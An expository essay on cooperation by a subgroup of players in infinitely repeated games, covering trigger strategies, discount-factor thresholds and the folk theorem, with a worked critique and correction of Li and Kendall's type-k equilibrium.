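# Cooperation sustained by a subgroup of players in repeated games

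## Repeated games and punishment: the background

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation repeatedly, and each can see how the others behaved before. Firms that set prices every month in one market play such a game, and so do farmers who share a water source. If the players meet only once, each may do best by acting selfishly. Over many meetings, a player who cheats can expect the others to retaliate, and this can keep people cooperating even where no court will enforce a contract.

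Agreements of this kind need not include everybody. For example, some firms in an industry may join a cartel while their rivals stay out. In subgroup cooperation, k of the n players (the insiders) cooperate with one another and punish any insider who cheats, while the other n − k players (the outsiders) act for themselves. Whether the insiders can keep cooperating depends on what each would gain by cheating and lose afterwards.

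### A single round

The stage game is the game that the players repeat. It consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's payoff under every combination of actions.

Suppose ten players each hold one unit of money. Without knowing what the others are doing, each player either keeps the unit or contributes it to a common fund. Every contributed unit pays 0.4 to each of the ten players, whether or not they contributed, so a unit that costs its owner 1 is worth 4 to the group. Each player ends with 1 if all ten keep their money and with 10 × 0.4 = 4 if all ten contribute.

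Even so, a player who cares only about this round should keep the unit. If m of the other nine players contribute, a player who keeps the unit ends with 1 + 0.4m, and a player who contributes it ends with 0.4(m + 1), or 0.4 + 0.4m. Keeping is better by 0.6 whatever m is, because a contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from contributing |
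|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

A stage-game Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in one round from which no player gains by switching alone. The ten-player game has exactly one, in which everybody keeps. Each player then gets 1, although 4 was possible. The best-known game with this structure is the two-player prisoners' dilemma. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) uses a version in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

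Punishment calls for a second yardstick, the minimax payoff: the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In symbols, if uᵢ is player i's payoff, aᵢ is i's action and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else, then i's minimax payoff is

vᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ].

In the ten-player game, the worst that nine players can do to the tenth is to keep their money. The tenth player then does best by keeping its money too, and gets a payoff of 1. The minimax and Nash payoffs happen to be equal in this game.

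A player's Nash payoff and minimax payoff can also be far apart. *War and Peace*, Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005), describes a game between Rowena and Colin. Rowena decides whether each of them receives 10 or whether she receives 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to acquiesce or to punish, and if he punishes, both get nothing. In a single round, Rowena chooses the greedy division and Colin acquiesces, since 1 is better than 0. Rowena's Nash payoff is therefore 100, but her minimax payoff is 0 because Colin can always punish, so he can threaten her with a loss of up to 100.

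### Many rounds and a threat

In a repeated game, a strategy is a plan that specifies an action after every possible history of play. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, explained why it matters a good deal whether the players know when the last round will come. In a known last round, the players have no future rounds in which to punish each other, so they treat it as a single game. Any threat made in the round before is then empty, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Repeated Games* point out that even a prisoners' dilemma known to end after 1,000,000 rounds has defection throughout as its only Nash equilibrium outcome. (Stage games with several Nash equilibria can be exceptions, since the players can threaten to end on a bad one.) To avoid this problem, theorists usually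 assume infinitely many rounds. Rubinstein granted that nobody plans over an infinite horizon and defended the assumption as an approximation.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. A payoff of 1 is worth δ if it comes one round from now and δ² if it comes in two. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (Hoang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) also interprets δ as the probability that the game continues after each round, with perfectly patient players. The arithmetic is the same, so a high δ can describe a patient player or a relationship that is likely to last. A payoff of x in every round forever is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ).

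A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until someone breaks the agreement, then switches to a punishing action. In the harshest version, the "grim" trigger, the punishment never ends. Milder versions return to cooperation after a set number of rounds.

Whether the grim trigger deters a given player is a matter of three payoffs. Let C be what the player gets in each round of cooperation, D the payoff in the one round in which the player cheats while the others still cooperate, and P the payoff in each round of punishment afterwards, with D greater than C and C greater than P. Staying in the agreement is worth C/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth D now and P in every later round, or D + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

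C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives the test:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus C − P, the loss in each round of punishment. The agreement needs more patience from the players when the gain from cheating is larger, and less when the punishment is harsher. Checking one round is enough, because a player faces the same choice in every round of unbroken cooperation.

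Suppose all ten players contribute and agree that if anyone ever keeps, everyone will keep from then on. Then C is 4 and P is 1. A lone keeper among nine contributors gets D = 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, so δ must be at least 0.6/3.6, or one sixth. Rowena needs much more patience to cooperate. She gets 100 from greed, 10 from sharing and 0 under punishment, so her threshold is 90/100. Aumann noted that cooperation fails if a dollar next year is worth less than 90 cents today. For the prisoners' dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half.

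The test assumes that the others will carry out the punishment. This is a safe assumption about each of the ten players individually, because keeping is a player's best reply when everyone else keeps, so the punishment is itself a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Colin's threat is less credible. He gives up the 1 he could get by acquiescing in each round in which he punishes, and Aumann acknowledged that punishing for ever would not be in his interest. Subgame-perfect equilibrium addresses this problem by requiring the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which somebody has cheated. To meet this stricter standard, Colin punishes Rowena only until her greed has become unprofitable, and if he fails to punish her, she punishes him by dividing greedily. Aumann compared this to a motorist who does not offer a policeman a bribe for fear of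 being reported, and a policeman who refuses bribes for the same reason.

### The folk theorem and its two versions

The ten players could agree on many arrangements besides contributing every time. Five might contribute in odd rounds and the other five in even rounds. Contributors would then get 2 and keepers 3, and each player would average about 2.5. The folk theorem describes in general which of these arrangements an equilibrium can support. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, its name comes from the 1950s, when several game theorists believed that long repetition should make cooperation possible. Aumann stated the result precisely and generally, and proved it, in 1959.

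A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can produce it as an average of stage-game outcomes, for instance by rotating among them. By the folk theorem, any feasible list that gives every player more than the minimax payoff can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, set out the version with discounting. Write V for the set of feasible lists and w = (w₁, …, wₙ) for one of them. Then:

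If w is in V and wᵢ > vᵢ for every player i, there is some δ* < 1 such that, whenever δ* < δ < 1, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player i's average payoff is wᵢ.

The average here is the discounted average, (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …), where u₁, u₂, u₃, … are one player's payoffs in successive rounds. The factor 1 − δ puts the total back on the scale of a single round. The proof uses a trigger strategy. Everyone plays the actions that produce w, and if one player departs from them, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. When the agreed actions are the same in every round, the test above gives player i a threshold of (D − wᵢ)/(D − vᵢ), which is below 1 because wᵢ is greater than vᵢ.

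The other version drops discounting. Players care about their long-run average payoff, meaning the average over the first T rounds as T grows without limit. The theorem then becomes an exact description:

The Nash equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game are the lists w in V with wᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every player i.

The strict inequality has become a weak one, so payoffs equal to the minimax payoff now qualify. With discounting, punishment cannot lower the payoff of a player whose agreed payoff is already the minimax payoff. In the patience test, C then equals P and the threshold is 1, so if the player can gain by cheating for one round, no δ below 1 will prevent it. With long-run averages, a gain over any finite number of rounds disappears from the average, so holding the cheater to the minimax payoff afterwards is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

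With discounting, some payoffs equal to the minimax can still be sustained in equilibrium. If all ten players keep their money in every round, for example, each gets exactly the minimax payoff, and this is an equilibrium for any δ because no player can gain by deviating. The folk theorem's strict inequality is therefore sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. This matters for *On Nash Equilibrium and Evolutionarily Stable States*, where Li and Kendall (2015) presented their type-k equilibrium, in which k players coordinate and police one another, as a case that the folk theorem misses. They quoted the theorem in its strict form but measured payoffs as averages over rounds.

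Both versions above concern Nash equilibrium, which does not require punishments to be credible. An earlier result by the economist James Friedman uses credible punishments and covers any feasible list of payoffs that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. The punishment is a return to that equilibrium, which no player has an individual reason to abandon. In the ten-player game this restriction excludes nothing, because the Nash payoff and the minimax payoff are both 1. Fudenberg and Maskin considered harsher punishments and proved that the discounted theorem still holds for two players when punishments must be credible. For three or more players they added a condition that in effect lets the group reward or punish its members separately.

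Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample shows how the folk theorem can fail when players' payoffs always move together. Three players each choose one of two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet for every discount factor δ below 1, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives any player an average payoff below 1/4, because the punishers cannot be rewarded without equally rewarding the player being punished.

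The folk theorem allows many outcomes, perhaps too many. It covers an agreement that pays the ten players 4 each and one that pays them 1.01 each, and gives no reason to expect one over the other. The Ohio State notes raise the question of whether game theory loses all its predictive power at this point.

### When only some of the players agree

All of this work treats cheating by a single player as the threat to an agreement. Fudenberg and Maskin's proofs let the players ignore a breach by several people at once, and Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, describe the standard approach as one in which only individuals choose actions. The ten-player calculation also included everyone in the agreement, so a player who cheated lost the other nine players' contributions in every later round.

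If only k of the ten players agree to contribute, the others keep their unit in every round and still collect 0.4 for each unit the contributors put in. The only threat the contributors can make against one another is to stop contributing.

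## Type-k equilibrium: a group of k players who police one another

Li and Kendall defined agreements of this kind in general terms. Their main interest was evolution, but their definitions apply to any game that the same players repeat forever. They also analysed two three-player games in which two players cooperate at the third's expense. This analysis is sound apart from one miscalculated threshold, but their general claims need more correction.

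### The definitions and the first proposition

Players who cannot talk to each other may find it hard to coordinate. Suppose two players each choose L or R, and each gets 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Neither player cares who chooses L and who chooses R, but neither knows which the other will choose. Li and Kendall solved this problem with reactive strategies, in which a player responds to the other players' past actions. Both players choose at random until their choices differ, and then both repeat those choices. Each random round succeeds with probability one half, so the chance that they have not succeeded after ten rounds is below one in a thousand.

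A trigger strategy is also reactive, and it can hold a group together once the group has formed. In Li and Kendall's Definition 1, a type-k coordination is an arrangement among k players, with 2 ≤ k ≤ n. Each insider has an assigned action, and if any of them departs from it, all the insiders switch together to minimax strategies, which are meant to push the deviator down to the minimax payoff. The arrangement is worthwhile only if every insider gets more than the minimax payoff, whatever the outsiders do.

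Definition 2 adds a condition about the group as a whole. A type-k coordination in an infinitely repeated game is a type-k equilibrium if the k insiders have no incentive to abandon their strategies simultaneously. Li and Kendall wrote the condition as an inequality:

uᵢ(s′₁, …, s′ₖ, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ) ≤ uᵢ(s̄₁, …, s̄ₖ, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ).

Players 1 to k are the insiders, s̄ marks the strategies they agreed on, and s′ marks any others they might adopt together. The outsiders' strategies, sₖ₊₁ to sₙ, are the same on both sides of the inequality, which must hold for every insider i, every alternative s′ and every choice by the outsiders. It covers only the coalition of all k insiders, whereas the older concepts of strong and coalition-proof equilibrium also consider other coalitions.

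By Proposition 1, every type-k equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Li and Kendall proved this by sorting the players by payoff. If everybody gets more than the minimax payoff, they used the folk theorem. Nobody can get less, because any player can secure the minimax payoff by playing a best reply in every round. That leaves the case in which some outsiders get exactly the minimax payoff. Those outsiders are already playing best replies, so they cannot gain by changing. An insider who cheats gains for one round and then gets only the minimax payoff, because the other insiders retaliate. Payoffs are averaged over all rounds, so the one-round gain does not raise the insider's average payoff.

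The appeal to the folk theorem is mistaken, because the theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium produces a given list of payoffs, not that the particular strategies under discussion are an equilibrium. The mistake does little harm, since the argument about best replies and retaliation does not depend on the theorem. That argument also has a gap concerning who carries out the punishment, but this does not affect either of Li and Kendall's games.

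### Two prisoners and a police player

The first game is a prisoners' dilemma with a third player. The prisoners, X and Y, each choose D (defect) or C (cooperate). The police player, Z, chooses L or R and gains whatever the prisoners lose, so the three payoffs add up to zero. Each entry in the table lists the payoffs of X, Y and Z in that order.

| X and Y choose | Z chooses L | Z chooses R |
|---|---|---|
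| D, D | −3, −3, 6 | −2, −2, 4 |
| D, C | 1, −5, 4 | 2, −4, 2 |
| C, D | −5, 1, 4 | −4, 2, 2 |
| C, C | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |

Each prisoner does better with D whatever the others choose, and Z gets 2 more from L in every row. The stage game therefore has one Nash equilibrium, (D, D, L), in which the prisoners get −3 each and Z gets 6.

Now suppose X and Y agree to play C until one of them plays D, and then to play D forever. As long as both keep to the agreement, Z plays L and all three get 0. If X cheats in round 3, the game goes as follows.

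| Round | Actions | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | C, C, L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | D, C, L | 1 | −5 | 4 |
| 4 and later | D, D, L | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Discounted to round 3, cheating is worth 1 − 3δ/(1 − δ) to X, and keeping the agreement is worth 0. X therefore keeps it if 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, if δ ≥ 1/4, and the same goes for Y. At δ = 0.2 a prisoner gains 0.25 by cheating, so the agreement fails, while at δ = 0.5 cheating loses 2. The threshold would be the same if Z played R in every round, because the prisoners would then get 1 from cooperating, 2 from cheating and −2 under punishment, and (2 − 1)/(2 + 2) is also 1/4. The threat is credible because it is a return to the stage-game Nash equilibrium.

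The agreement lowers Z's payoff by 6 in every round, but switching to R would lower it further, from 0 to −2. Z also cannot influence later rounds, because X and Y respond only to each other. L is therefore Z's better choice in every round for any δ, including zero, so X and Y don't need to threaten or reward Z.

### Two players who take turns

In Li and Kendall's second game, X, Y and Z each choose L or R. L is again the dominant choice for all three, and the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game is (L, L, L), which pays 2 to each. These are the payoffs when Z chooses L:

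| | Y chooses L | Y chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| X chooses L | 2, 2, 2 | 9, 1, −1 |
| X chooses R | 1, 9, −1 | 3, 3, 4 |

X and Y can do well by taking turns. In one round X plays L and Y plays R, and in the next they swap. Whoever plays L gets 9 and whoever plays R gets 1, so each averages 5. If either breaks the pattern, both play L forever and get 2.

The player receiving 9 has no reason to cheat, since switching to R would bring only 3. The player whose turn it is to accept 1 could get 2 by playing L. Li and Kendall compared this gain of 1 with the average loss in each later round, 5 − 2 = 3. By this comparison, cooperation would require 3δ/(1 − δ) > 1, or δ > 1/4, which they called a necessary condition.

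It is not necessary, because the player who accepts 1 now gets 9 in the very next round, and a player who discounts the future values an early 9 more than a late one. The exact value of keeping to the pattern is

1 + 9δ + δ² + 9δ³ + … = (1 + 9δ)/(1 − δ²).

Taking turns is worth (1 + 9δ)/(1 − δ²) and cheating is worth 2/(1 − δ), so taking turns is at least as good when 1 + 9δ ≥ 2 + 2δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/7. At δ = 0.2, which is below Li and Kendall's threshold, taking turns is worth about 2.92 and cheating 2.5. Their general inequality for discounted games also gives 1/7 if the payoffs of 9 and 1 are entered in the order the player receives them.

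The order of high and low payoffs affects how patient the players must be. Suppose X and Y swapped roles every two rounds instead of every round. Each would still average 5, but a player at the start of a low spell would get 1 twice before the first 9. The condition becomes 1 + 9δ² ≥ 2 + 2δ², so δ must be at least about 0.38. Modica (2025), in *Notes for Repeated Games*, checked a similar cycle for each player at each point. Two players alternate between mutual cooperation, which pays 4 each, and rounds in which player 1 defects for 6 while player 2 cooperates for −2. Player 1 will stay in the cycle if δ is at least about 0.475, but player 2 needs a δ of about 0.77. An agreement therefore lasts only if every member is patient enough to keep to it even when most tempted to defect.

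Z gets −1 in every round under X and Y's agreement, instead of 2 without it. Z could retaliate by playing R, which cuts the 9 to 7, but this would lower Z's own payoff by another 1 per round and would not break the agreement. X and Y would still average 4, twice what they get without cooperating, and they would need a δ of only 1/5.

Another agreement in the same game would suit Z much better. If X and Y both play R, they get 3 each and Z gets 4, so all three do better than in the stage-game Nash equilibrium. Li and Kendall counted this as a type-3 equilibrium. But X and Y each prefer an average of 5 to a steady 3, and mutual R is much harder to sustain. If Z plays L, a player who deviates from mutual R gets 9 for one round and 2 afterwards, so δ must be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 2) = 6/7. So X and Y have good reason to choose the agreement that leaves Z worse off, however patient they are.

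### Whether the folk theorem misses these equilibria

Li and Kendall argued against the folk theorem using the prisoners' agreement, in which Z gets exactly the minimax payoff. That payoff is 0, because the worst X and Y can do to Z is to both play C, and Z's best reply then gives Z 0. The prisoners therefore hold Z to the minimax payoff simply by cooperating with each other. The same thing happens in the turn-taking game, where Z's minimax payoff is −1.

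But Li and Kendall measured payoffs as averages, and the average-payoff version of the theorem already includes the boundary, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove in a few lines in *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*. The prisoners' agreement gives payoffs of 0, 0 and 0 against minimax payoffs of −3, −3 and 0, so the theorem covers it. Fudenberg and Maskin noted in 1986 that boundary payoffs qualify even when punishments must be credible, as long as players care about long-run averages.

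Li and Kendall's argument is stronger with discounting. *A counterexample to the folk theorem with discounting* (Forges, Mertens and Neyman, 1986) gives a game in which the equilibrium payoffs do not fill the whole set of feasible payoffs at or above the minimax, even as the discount factor approaches one. Fudenberg and Maskin cited this example as the reason for their strict inequality, so each agreement on the boundary must be checked separately. Their discounted theorem with credible punishments does not cover the prisoners either, because for three players it requires payoffs that can vary in three independent directions, and payoffs that must add up to zero vary in only two. Friedman's theorem does not apply because Z does worse than in the stage-game Nash equilibrium.

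Yet the direct calculation shows that the prisoners' agreement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/4. Li and Kendall had therefore found a case that the standard discounted theorems do not cover, though it does not contradict them. The strict theorem covers many other type-k equilibria. If five of the ten players in the contribution game contribute, for instance, each contributor gets 2 and each outsider gets 3, both well above the minimax payoff of 1.

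Li and Kendall may have overestimated the novelty because of how they understood Nash equilibrium. They wrote that game theory assumes players believe their own deviation will not cause anyone else to deviate, and they called this unreasonable in repeated games, where players react to one another. But a player in a Nash equilibrium takes the others' strategies as given, and in a repeated game a strategy includes those reactions. The standard theory of trigger strategies relies on this, because when X considers playing D, X takes as given Y's whole strategy, including Y's plan to play D forever after a breach.

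### Which joint changes matter

The inequality in Definition 2 is stronger than Li and Kendall's description of it, and neither of their games satisfies it. Read literally, it rules out any joint change that raises the payoff of even one insider. X gets 1 by playing D against Y's C, but only 0 from the agreement.

The problem remains even if the inequality covers only cases where every insider changes strategy, which Y does not do in this example. If X plays D in every round and Y plays D in one round out of a hundred, both have changed, and X gets 1 in ninety-nine rounds and −3 in one, for an average of 0.96. The turn-taking game has the same problem, since X would get 9 in every round if Y always played R. Hardly any agreement could pass this test, because an insider can usually think of a version in which the other insiders give more and get less.

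A workable condition is that no joint change makes every insider better off. This fits Li and Kendall, who also described a type-k equilibrium as a Pareto optimum for the group, meaning that no member can do better unless another does worse. Both of their games satisfy the condition. While Z plays L, the prisoners' payoffs add up to 0 if both cooperate, −4 if one defects and −6 if both do, so no plan can give both of them more than 0. In the turn-taking game, X and Y together get 10 when their choices differ, 6 when both play R and 4 when both play L, so no plan can give both of them more than 5.

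The condition narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one. For example, X and Y could agree that X gets the 9 in three rounds out of four, so that X averages 7 and Y averages 3. Players who are patient enough can sustain any split of the 10 in which both average more than 2, and none of these splits is better for both players than another. As with the folk theorem, the choice among them must depend on something else, such as bargaining or custom.

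Li and Kendall also claimed that the type-k equilibria make up the Pareto frontier of all Nash equilibria in the repeated game. Their first game is a counterexample. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so no player can gain without another losing, and every Nash equilibrium is on the frontier. Playing (D, D, L) in every round is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not a type-k equilibrium for any group. X and Y get only their minimax payoffs, so only Z could be an insider, and a group needs at least two. The claim is true only if one ignores the outsiders' payoffs.

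They also described type-k equilibrium as more stable than Nash equilibrium, because the insiders do not want to abandon it as a group. In the body of the article, however, they defined stability by what happens after a small change in one player's strategy, and concluded that a type-k equilibrium is unstable unless it is also a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In the prisoners' example, X and Y will not agree to stop cooperating, but a single mistaken D by either of them sets off the trigger, and both then get −3 instead of 0 for the rest of the game.

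### When no group can form

According to Li and Kendall's Proposition 2, an infinitely repeated game with two or more Nash equilibria has at least one type-k equilibrium. They started from a Nash equilibrium other than the minimax profile, in which everybody plays a minimax strategy, and argued that at least two players must get more than their minimax payoffs in this equilibrium. If these players cannot all gain from a joint change, the equilibrium is already of type k. Otherwise, they change to an arrangement that they cannot jointly improve, which is a type-k equilibrium.

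The proposition is false for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The example below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player chooses L | Column player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses T | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Row player chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Both (T, L) and (B, L) are Nash equilibria, and playing either one in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game. With two players, the only possible group consists of both. Each would have to get more than the minimax payoff of 0, but their payoffs always add up to 0, so no type-k equilibrium can exist.

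Every two-player zero-sum game has this feature, however many equilibria it has. By a theorem in the lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games*, all Nash equilibria of such a game give a given player the same payoff. Repetition cannot give either player more, because each gets at least their minimax payoff in any equilibrium, repeated or not, and the two minimax payoffs add up to zero. Carmona (2003), in *Equilibrium Outcomes of Repeated Two-Person, Zero-Sum Games*, proved the stronger result that in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players play a stage-game Nash equilibrium in every round, under quite general assumptions about how they value the future.

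Li and Kendall's argument fails when it counts the players who get more than their minimax payoffs. They ruled out exactly one such player and concluded that there must be at least two, overlooking the possibility of none. There can also be exactly one. In the one-round equilibrium of Aumann's game, Rowena gets more than her minimax payoff, while Colin gets only his, the 1 that he can always secure by acquiescing. That game does have a type-2 equilibrium, since Rowena and Colin can get 10 each, but Li and Kendall's argument does not establish it.

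Whether a group can form depends on whether two or more players have something to gain from one another. The number of Nash equilibria is a poor guide to this. For example, the prisoners' stage game has only one equilibrium, but X and Y can still form a group.

### Outsiders who need no threat

The most useful part of Li and Kendall's work is their treatment of outsiders. In the prisoners' game and the turn-taking game, the insiders threaten only one another, and the outsider needs no threat because L is already its best reply. More generally, if insiders never react to what an outsider does, the outsider's action today cannot change how they play tomorrow, so it can do no better than choose its best reply in each round. A group of k players therefore has to police only its own k members, whatever the size of n.

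Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, had already studied a closely related problem, in which some players are present in every round and others play only once. Short-run players have no future in the game, so they always play a best reply to the current round. The long-run players punish any of their own who deviates and ignore deviations by short-run players. Fudenberg and colleagues proved a version of the folk theorem for the long-run players, assuming that everyone can observe how the others randomise. If the long-run players' possible payoffs can vary in as many independent directions as there are long-run players, and those players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give them any payoffs that are compatible with the short-run players' best replies and above a certain minimum. An outsider in a type-k equilibrium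 may stay forever, but it behaves like a short-run player because nobody responds to what it does.

Li and Kendall's proof of Proposition 1 has a gap because it assumes that the remaining insiders can hold a cheat to the minimax payoff. That is the lowest payoff to which all n − 1 other players together can hold a player, and outsiders have no reason to join in. Suppose we swap the prisoners' payoffs between the two columns of the prisoners' game and leave Z's payoffs unchanged. Z still plays L, which now gives the prisoners the milder payoffs: 1 each for cooperating, 2 for a lone defector and −2 each for mutual defection. A prisoner's minimax payoff is still −3, but holding a prisoner to it requires Z to play R, which Z will not do.

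A prisoner who cheats will therefore get −2 in later rounds, not −3. The true threshold for δ is (2 − 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/4, while using the minimax payoff gives (2 − 1)/(2 + 3) = 1/5. At δ = 0.22, Li and Kendall's formula for discounted games would predict cooperation, but each prisoner would do better to cheat. Proposition 1 also fails if an insider's agreed payoff is above the minimax payoff but below what the insider would get when only the other insiders punish, because that insider will cheat at any δ.

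Fudenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming, when they calculated the floor, that short-run players always play best replies. In one of their examples, a long-run player chooses U or D and faces a series of opponents, each of whom chooses L, M or R. The long-run player's payoff is listed first.

| | Opponent chooses L | Opponent chooses M | Opponent chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run player chooses U | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
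| Long-run player chooses D | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

Although R would hold the long-run player to −2, no short-run opponent will choose it, because the opponent always gets −1 from R and 2 from L. The harshest punishment an opponent might willingly carry out is L, which lets the long-run player get 0 by playing U, so the long-run player's floor is 0.

Even this punishment needs the cooperation of the player who suffers it. An opponent prefers M to L unless the long-run player chooses D at least half the time, and choosing D that often against L gives the long-run player −1/2 or less. The long-run player will accept this only in return for better payoffs after the punishment, and Fudenberg and colleagues showed that patient players can arrange this.

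The complication does not arise in the contribution game, because the outsiders' best reply is to keep their money, which is also the harshest punishment they can impose on a contributor who cheats.

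## What each member must gain, and the smallest group that qualifies

A threat of punishment can hold a group together only if its members have something to lose. For this reason Li and Kendall required every insider to get more than the minimax payoff, whatever the outsiders do. The condition is the fourth inequality in their article:

vᵢ < uᵢ(s̄₁, …, s̄ₖ, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ).

The left side is insider i's minimax payoff, and the right side is what i gets when the k insiders keep to their agreement and the outsiders play sₖ₊₁ through sₙ.

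The payoffs must be averages over many rounds, because X and Y in the turn-taking game each get less than their minimax payoff in every second round.

### Four meanings of "better off"

Inequality (4) compares the agreement with the minimax payoff, but an insider could also compare it with other things. If three of the ten players in the contribution game contribute, each of the three gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

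| Test | Three contributors out of ten | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax: more than the minimax payoff, when outsiders do what is best for themselves | 1.2 against 1 | Any agreement whose members are tempted to cheat |
| Nash: more than in the stage-game Nash equilibrium | 1.2 against 1 | An agreement that gives way to that equilibrium when somebody cheats |
| Worst case: more than the minimax payoff, even if outsiders do as much harm as they can | 1.2 against 1 | No equilibrium, but it protects members from hostile or careless outsiders |
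| Leaving: more than the member would get by leaving while the others carry on | 1.2 against 1.8 | An agreement that members can leave without punishment |

The minimax test is the most basic, because with discounting no punishment can deter a tempted member who already gets only the minimax payoff.

The Nash test can be harder to pass than the minimax test. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. In the Nash equilibrium each makes 4 units and earns 16. If they agree that one firm, the leader, will make 6 units and the other, the follower, will make 3, the price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The follower's minimax payoff is 0, because the leader could produce enough to push the price to 0, so 9 passes the minimax test but fails the Nash test. If any breach brought back the Nash equilibrium, the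 follower would break the agreement to earn 16 instead of 9. Fudenberg and Maskin gave this kind of outcome, known as a Stackelberg outcome, as one that Friedman's theorem does not cover. A threat that would leave a disobedient follower with less than 9 can support it.

Both tests are based on the payoff-improvement condition, which requires every insider to do better in the agreement than in the punishment that replaces it. In the patience test, this means C must be greater than P. If the punishment is a return to the stage-game Nash equilibrium, the condition is the same as the Nash test.

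No group in the contribution game can pass the leaving test, because a contributor who leaves gains 0.6 for as long as the others keep contributing, whatever the size of the group. A group with trigger strategies does not need to pass it, because the others stop contributing when a member leaves. International treaties often lack such a threat, so *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, a study of pollution agreements, sets two separate conditions for a coalition of countries to form: cooperation must be profitable, and no member may gain by free riding on the rest.

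### A police player who could hurt everyone

Read literally, inequality (4) is the worst-case test, which is stronger than an equilibrium needs. The prisoners' game passes this test, since X and Y each get 0 or 1 from cooperating, depending on Z's choice, and their minimax payoff is −3. But suppose Z has a third option, S, which shuts the game down for a round. Whatever X and Y choose, S gives each of them −10 and Z −20.

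Z can now hold a prisoner to −10, so the prisoners' minimax payoff falls from −3 to −10. If Z plays S in every round, X and Y also get −10 when they cooperate, which is no more than their minimax payoff. Inequality (4) therefore fails, and by Li and Kendall's condition X and Y cannot form a group.

In fact, X and Y can cooperate as before. Playing S would lower Z's payoff now and bring Z nothing later, because X and Y respond only to each other. L therefore remains Z's best choice, and the prisoners still need only a δ of 1/4. Z might threaten to play S until they defect, and if they believed this they would not cooperate. But inequality (4) is supposed to show whether a cooperative equilibrium can exist, and here one does.

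Li and Kendall's condition for discounted games wrongly assumes that outsiders will help punish a cheat. The unused option S also lowers the threshold in that condition from 1/4 to 1/11.

Both problems disappear if we assume the outsiders play best responses before and after a breach. Li and Kendall did this only for play before a breach, working out the outsiders' best responses to the agreed strategies after stating the inequality.

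Theorists of coalitions have had the same argument about the alpha core. An outcome is in the alpha core if no coalition can guarantee its members a better result, whatever everyone else does. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* points out that a coalition must then guard even against actions that the others would not rationally choose. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) makes the objection for goods that benefit everyone, such as cleaner air, where the worst case is that all outsiders stop contributing. It suggests that this might be a very unreasonable forecast of what outsiders would do in their own interest.

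### The smallest group that gains

If k of the ten players contribute, each insider gets 0.4k and each outsider gets 1 + 0.4k. Without an agreement, everybody gets 1. The insiders gain only if 0.4k is more than 1, so k must be more than 2.5. The smallest k that meets this payoff-improvement condition, called the minimum viable size, is three.

| Insiders (k) | Each insider gets | Each outsider gets | Insider's gain over no agreement |
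|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | no outsiders | 3.0 |

Two contributors would each lose 0.2 per round compared with no agreement, so the threat to stop contributing would not deter anyone. Three contributors each gain 0.2, although outsiders always get 1 more than insiders. Whether the three are patient enough for so small a gain to keep them contributing is a separate question.

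The contribution game belongs to a standard family of public goods games, which Barcelo and Capraro (2014) define in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*. Each unit contributed gives every one of the N players γ, where γ lies between 1/N and 1. The minimum viable size is the smallest whole number above 1/γ. The limits on γ keep this number between 2 and N. If γ were above 1, a player would gain by contributing alone, and if it were below 1/N, players would lose even if everyone contributed.

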